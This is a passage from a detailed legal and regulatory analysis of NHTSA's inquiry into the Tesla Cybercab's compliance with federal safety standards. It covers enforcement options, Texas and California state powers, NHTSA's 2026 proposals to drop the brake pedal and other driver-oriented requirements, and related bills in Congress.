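If a court did consider it, dated records would be Tesla's best evidence. A legal analysis written before the first certificate would suggest that Tesla took the problem seriously, provided it went through each provision and dealt honestly with NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google and the agency's objections to Zoox. So would notes of the meetings in which Tesla says it was open with the agency, particularly if officials heard the theory and did not object.

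An email from an engineer or lawyer warning that the car didn't comply would badly damage Tesla's defense if nobody had seriously answered it. So would a failed test that Tesla discarded without a good reason, or an analysis written only after NHTSA asked for it. Tesla would also have to explain why it relied on a reading of the brake rule that NHTSA had already rejected more than once, instead of first asking for a new interpretation.

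The defence may also be weaker for later cars, because Tesla certifies each Cybercab as it builds it. If NHTSA made an initial decision against the Cybercab, Tesla could hardly say that it had no reason to know of a problem when it certified cars after that.

### Asking a court to stop sales

For a company that plans to build millions of Cybercabs, an injunction would be worse than the largest possible fine. NHTSA cannot issue one itself. The Attorney General would have to sue in a federal district court, under U.S. Code section 30163, to stop Tesla from selling the car, offering it for sale or introducing it into interstate commerce. The power to stop sales applies to cars that nobody has yet bought in good faith for their own use, including Tesla's whole taxi fleet.

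Before seeking an injunction, NHTSA should normally warn Tesla, listen to its views and give it a reasonable chance to comply. It does not have to offer that chance if the violation was knowing and wilful. A court can still grant an injunction even if NHTSA gave no warning. The government could bring the case wherever the violation occurred or Tesla does business. If Tesla disobeyed the injunction, it could face criminal contempt.

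A lawsuit carries risks for NHTSA too. A judge would interpret the standards independently and, under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie*, could defer to NHTSA's reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. That probably matters little for the foot control, where the wording favours NHTSA. Tesla would have more room to argue about mirrors, and a loss there would bind the agency, which closing the Zoox case did not.

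### What Texas could do

A federal finding would not automatically end Tesla's service in Austin and Dallas. Since this spring, Texas has required companies to hold a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, and the Texas DMV announced on 2 June that enforcement had begun (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). To get the authorization, a company must state in writing that each vehicle meets certain conditions.

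One condition in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* is that the vehicle have "an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law", including the federal safety standards. The legislature more likely meant that the whole car must comply, because there are no federal standards for driving systems and a narrower reading would leave the mention of safety standards with almost no purpose. But the literal wording applies only to the driving system, so Tesla could argue that a missing brake pedal doesn't breach the condition.

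If the condition covers the whole car, a final federal decision would make Tesla's statement untrue, and Tesla would have 30 days to update it. The state's motor vehicle department could also ask for a current version, which Tesla would have to send within five calendar days under Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). If Tesla failed to send one, the department could suspend the authorization immediately. Tesla also has to update its documents whenever it adds a vehicle, so it could not leave an old statement on file while the fleet grew.

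The law is less clear about what happens if Tesla sends an update admitting that the cars don't comply. It bars such cars from driving themselves on Texas roads, but its criminal offence covers operating without an authorization or an emergency plan, not breaking a federal standard. The power to suspend immediately applies to missing paperwork.

The department can use its other power only if it finds that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. A missing mirror would not prove this. Even with such a finding, the department must give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem before suspending its authorization. The company can then demand a hearing, and it gets its authorization back automatically if the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the department's final determination. Cities cannot intervene,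 because the law forbids them to regulate automated vehicles.

### What California could do

A finding against the Cybercab would hurt Tesla less in California, where its robotaxis still carry human supervisors. Manufacturers need a permit from the California DMV to deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, and the state's rules require those vehicles to meet the federal standards. The finding would therefore block a future Cybercab service there unless Tesla changed the car or obtained an exemption.

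If Tesla did get a California permit, the state would have more flexible powers than Texas. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a power to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. California took no public action against Zoox while NHTSA was reviewing its federal compliance, but after a final decision against Tesla, there would be no pending review to wait for.

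## Would the proposed rule changes settle the matter?

In 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to six safety standards so that a car designed without manual controls would no longer need certain equipment meant for a driver. The changes would let Tesla build future Cybercabs without a brake pedal. They would not remove the mirror requirement, and they would do little for the cars Tesla has already built. By early December, there were no reports that NHTSA had finalized any of the changes.

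| Standard | Proposed in 2026 | Comments closed | Change for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102: gear display | 16 March | 15 April | No display required |
| Nos. 103 and 104: windshield defrosting and wiping | 16 March | 15 April | Neither standard applies |
| No. 110: tyre placard | 1 April | 1 May | Placard goes on the left side, or elsewhere with NHTSA's approval |
| No. 135: brakes | 26 June | 26 August | No foot or hand control required |
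| No. 108: lights | 23 October (announced) | 25 November | Fewer manual controls; optional cyan lamps |
| Nos. 101, 111 and 126: controls and displays, rear visibility, stability control | No proposal reported | – | NHTSA has said only that it intends to update them |

### The gear display, the windshield and the tyre placard

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would add nine words, "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls," to the cases in which a car need not display its gear. The display is meant to stop drivers from shifting by mistake, but in these cars the software does the shifting. Manufacturers could still show the gear. NHTSA logged only 11 comments on the proposal.

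NHTSA assumed in that notice that, without the change, manufacturers would seek exemptions rather than fit a display they did not need. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2016 letter to Google, in which it had agreed to treat the software as the driver who needs to know the gear. It was also wrong about Tesla, which sought no exemption.

Standards Nos. 103 and 104 exist so that a driver can see through the windshield. NHTSA (2026) proposed to exclude cars without manual controls from both, and to update some of the 1960s test methods for other cars. The agency warned that manufacturers would still have to keep sensors clear, because failing to do so could be a safety defect. That warning matters for the Cybercab, which relies on cameras to see the road. NHTSA also expects manufacturers to make sure passengers can get out safely, for example by letting them see outside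 or using the car's sensors to warn them of hazards.

National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) describes a proposed change to Standard No. 110. The change is minor. The existing standard requires a placard with tyre information on the driver's side, but a car without a driver's seat has no driver's side.

The March proposals are far simpler than the 2022 rule on protecting occupants, which contained more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that NHTSA may have kept the proposals short to finish them quickly. They are still not final, more than seven months after comments closed.

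### The brake proposal

The 26 June proposal would matter most to Tesla. It would require a foot control for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake only in vehicles with manual driving controls. In other vehicles, onboard systems would have to apply both brakes. A car could not rely solely on outside signals to brake, although a remote operator could presumably still brake it too.

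NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that every vehicle under the standard must meet the same stopping-distance criteria, so under the proposed changes a Cybercab would still have to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.

The tests need new instructions because the current ones have a tester press a pedal with a specified force. For a car without a pedal, NHTSA would define the "service brake control" as the part that turns an electronic command into braking force, such as a linear actuator. The manufacturer would specify what input that part needs. A tester would send the command and measure the stopping distance from that moment, whereas in an ordinary car the measurement starts when force reaches the pedal.

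According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA considers the two starting points functionally equivalent. That seems right, because the measured stopping distance includes any delay inside the braking system in both cases. At 100 km/h, a tenth of a second of delay adds about 2.8 metres. Tesla could run this test on an unmodified Cybercab and would no longer need a temporary pedal for it.

One requirement would become slightly stricter. The brake warning light currently has to be in the driver's view, but in a car without manual controls it would have to be visible from every seat. According to Sidley, NHTSA reasons that passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the car. The agency also asked whether a message in an app might work better. It might for a taxi, since the app could warn riders before they get in. The Cybercab has two seats and a large touchscreen, so Tesla should have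 no trouble with either version.

Parking brakes would no longer have to use friction in any vehicle. They would still have to stay engaged by mechanical means alone and hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope.

### Arguments over the pedal

NHTSA planned to close comments on 27 July but allowed another 30 days after the law firm Varnum asked for more time. Two objections arrived on the last day, a week before the Cybercab's launch.

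AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run motor vehicle agencies and traffic enforcement in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA to defer the change. It wrote that first responders have always used manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies, and it wanted people inside the car to be able to brake by hand or foot. It also objected that NHTSA would drop the pedal requirement without first deciding how a passenger should be able to stop the car, or how that mechanism should work with the automatic brakes. AAMVA added that a remote operator who controls any part of the vehicle should hold a suitable driving licence.

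The objection about stopping is a good one, because without a federal standard for stop buttons each manufacturer could design something different. AAMVA's point about emergency crews is weaker as an argument for keeping this rule. With only a brake pedal, a police officer could hold a car still but not drive it out of the way. That would also take a steering wheel and an accelerator, which the standards do not expressly require. If NHTSA wants emergency crews to be able to move these cars, it will need to write a rule for that purpose.

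The transport unions went further than AAMVA. TTD (2026) urged NHTSA to withdraw the proposal, describing it in its headline as removing "brake requirements for some motor vehicles". That could mislead, since the cars would still have brakes and would still have to pass the stopping tests.

NHTSA argues that a brake pedal adds nothing to safety if no human will ever drive the car. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, described the wider effort as "tearing down pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening the requirements that matter. The stopping tests would still detect bad brakes, so the objections mostly concern emergencies in which the software fails or someone needs to override it.

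### The lighting proposal

NHTSA announced its proposal on No. 108 on 23 October, a week before Tesla's answers were due. Most press coverage was about the colour of the proposed lamps. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the proposal would let manufacturers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps that come on only when the car is driving itself and nobody is expected to watch the road. The lamps would be optional, so a Cybercab without them would be legal.

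Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reported that the changes would also eliminate unnecessary manual controls, which concerns the Cybercab more than the lights do. That change would probably cover the manual turn-signal control that NHTSA questioned Tesla about, and perhaps the requirement that the signal cancel when the steering wheel turns. PRIA's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026), a summary of federal notices, gives 25 November as the close of comments, so NHTSA has had them all for less than two weeks.

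In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) suspects favouritism, and the article's description calls Tesla the only company with a car that has no steering wheel. Zoox has one too, and it sought relief from several standards, including No. 108. The lighting update had also been on the Department of Transportation's published agenda since spring 2025, and the cyan lamps originated with Mercedes-Benz. Tesla would benefit from the changes, but NHTSA had reasons to propose them that did not depend on Tesla.

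### Would the Cybercab qualify?

Most of these exceptions depend on a definition that NHTSA adopted in 2022. "Manually operated driving controls" are controls that let an occupant steer the car or change its speed in real time and in a "sustained" way. They must be positioned so that an occupant can use them, but they count even if no one is using them.

A Cybercab with no wheel or pedals might still not qualify, because Tesla staff can move a stranded one with a joystick on its touchscreen. NHTSA wrote in March that some automated cars may have manual controls "for specialized use", and that any car with manual controls must still meet all the existing requirements. Tesla could reply that moving a stranded car a short distance is not sustained driving. If NHTSA disagreed, Tesla might have to remove the joystick before it could leave out the pedal.

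The definition also affects removable controls. If Tesla certified a Cybercab with a plug-in wheel and pedals attached, the car would have manual controls when certified and could not use the exception. To use it, Tesla would have to certify new cars in the form that carries passengers. That would be simpler for everyone, and Tesla would no longer need the temporary-controls argument for the brake pedal. But it would not show that the argument was valid for earlier cars.

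### What would still be required

A car has to meet every applicable standard, so Tesla would remain open to challenge until NHTSA had finished every change the Cybercab needs. National Law Review said in September 2025 that splitting the work into small rules may speed it up, because NHTSA can begin with the easy ones. But finishing those early is of limited use to a manufacturer that is still waiting for a harder one.

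If NHTSA adopted all five proposals, Standard No. 102 would no longer be a problem for Tesla, No. 135 would no longer require a pedal, and No. 108 would probably be much easier to meet. Nos. 101 and 111, the other two standards that the Special Order covers because they assume a human driver, would not change.

Tesla could probably satisfy No. 101 with the touchscreen, but No. 111 would still require mirrors. NHTSA announced in July that it intends to update both standards, along with No. 126 on stability control.

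Other rules that assume a driver may also take longer to change. In April, the agency refused a request to change the visual seat-belt warnings for automated vehicles without a driver's seat. It said the request was outside the scope of that rulemaking and that warnings in such vehicles needed more study, according to Covington.

The mirrors shouldn't delay Tesla for long, because it could add them. Once the brake and lighting rules were final, a new Cybercab with two small mirrors and a suitable rearview image on its screen would have far fewer legal problems than one built today.

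### Cars already built

Section 30112 of the Safety Act requires a vehicle to meet the standards in effect on the date it is made. A Cybercab made in November 2026 must therefore meet the brake standard in effect that month, even if NHTSA repeals the pedal requirement the following summer. NHTSA also drafts its rules to apply by date of manufacture. The change to Nos. 103 and 104, for instance, would apply to vehicles made 180 days or more after the final rule is published.

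The 180 days come from the Safety Act, under which a new or amended standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it. The agency can choose another date if it shows good cause and finds that the date is in the public interest. It proposed to make the gear display change effective immediately, reasoning that manufacturers need no time to prepare for the removal of a requirement, and asked whether the placard rule could also take effect early. The same reasoning would apply to the brake pedal change. NHTSA can also let manufacturers follow a new rule voluntarily before it becomes mandatory. Either approach would help only cars built after the final rule.

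NHTSA's recent pace gives a rough idea of when that might be. In June 2026 it published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations, about a year after proposing them. The occupant-protection rule took about two years. If the brake rule takes one year, NHTSA will publish it around July 2027. At November's pace, Tesla would have registered about 5,000 Cybercabs in Texas by then. If the rule took effect 180 days later, the number built under the old standard would be about 8,000. Tesla hopes to build much faster, so the true figures could be far higher.

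NHTSA had only proposed dropping the pedal requirement, and the existing rule still applied to the Cybercabs that Tesla was building that week. Potter refers to the agency's "earlier decision to drop" the requirement, which makes the change sound final.

A new rule could still help the older cars indirectly. If NHTSA formally concluded that a pedal does not improve safety in a car like this, Tesla could cite that conclusion in a petition asking the agency to declare the violation inconsequential. An exemption that includes existing cars is also possible, but the limit of 2,500 cars a year makes it less useful as the fleet grows.

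### Bills in Congress

Congress could change the rules faster than NHTSA because it can rewrite the Safety Act, including the 2,500-vehicle limit on exemptions. In a late June survey, Covington describes three relevant bills and says several proposals before Congress could reform the exemption process.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would help Tesla most. It would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual driving controls. Its wording would determine whether it excused cars built before it became law, but statutes usually apply from enactment onwards.

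The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to decide on an exemption application. The agency would have met that deadline for Zoox with a few weeks to spare, but missed it badly for General Motors. The bill would also require NHTSA to review all its safety standards every four years, which might keep rules written for human drivers from staying in force so long.

By June, the third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had advanced furthest. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had approved it in late May with support from both parties, while the other two bills were still under consideration. But the Act's automation provisions cover commercial trucks and buses, which a different agency oversees, and it would not require NHTSA to write comparable rules for cars. No further progress on any of the three bills had been reported by early December, and any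 that Congress does not pass before the session ends in early January will have to start again.

### Is the inquiry a passing formality?

There is a respectable case that the proposed rule changes would settle the matter. NHTSA, which is investigating the missing brake pedal, has itself proposed to stop requiring one. More than two months before the inquiry began, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) described that proposal as clearing a path for Tesla and Zoox. It would be strange for NHTSA to make Tesla install thousands of pedals and then, perhaps within a year, declare them unnecessary. The agency also closed the Zoox case without a ruling. On this view, AQ26002 will probably stay open until the standards change, or end in an agreement, and Tesla will have gained a year or more of production by not waiting.

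That forecast may well be right about the pedal. It is less convincing about mirrors, for which NHTSA has not yet proposed a change. The brake rule could also be delayed or altered. If AAMVA persuaded the agency to keep a manual brake for emergencies, Tesla would need one in its new cars too. Opponents could also challenge a final rule in court.

The inquiry also matters for how self-certification works. If Tesla can certify a car contrary to the plain wording of a rule because the rule is likely to change, other manufacturers will have reason to act on proposed rules before they are adopted. Zoox accepted a limit on its fleet and a long list of conditions because its vehicle did not meet the standards. Zoox would be at a disadvantage against a rival that built the same kind of car without accepting either.

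The outcome also matters because of those conditions. When the standards no longer require pedals and mirrors, few robotaxi companies will need an exemption, and NHTSA will lose the chance to impose such terms. On the day it proposed the brake change, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that would have required participants to report on their automated vehicles. Manufacturers had shown little interest in joining.
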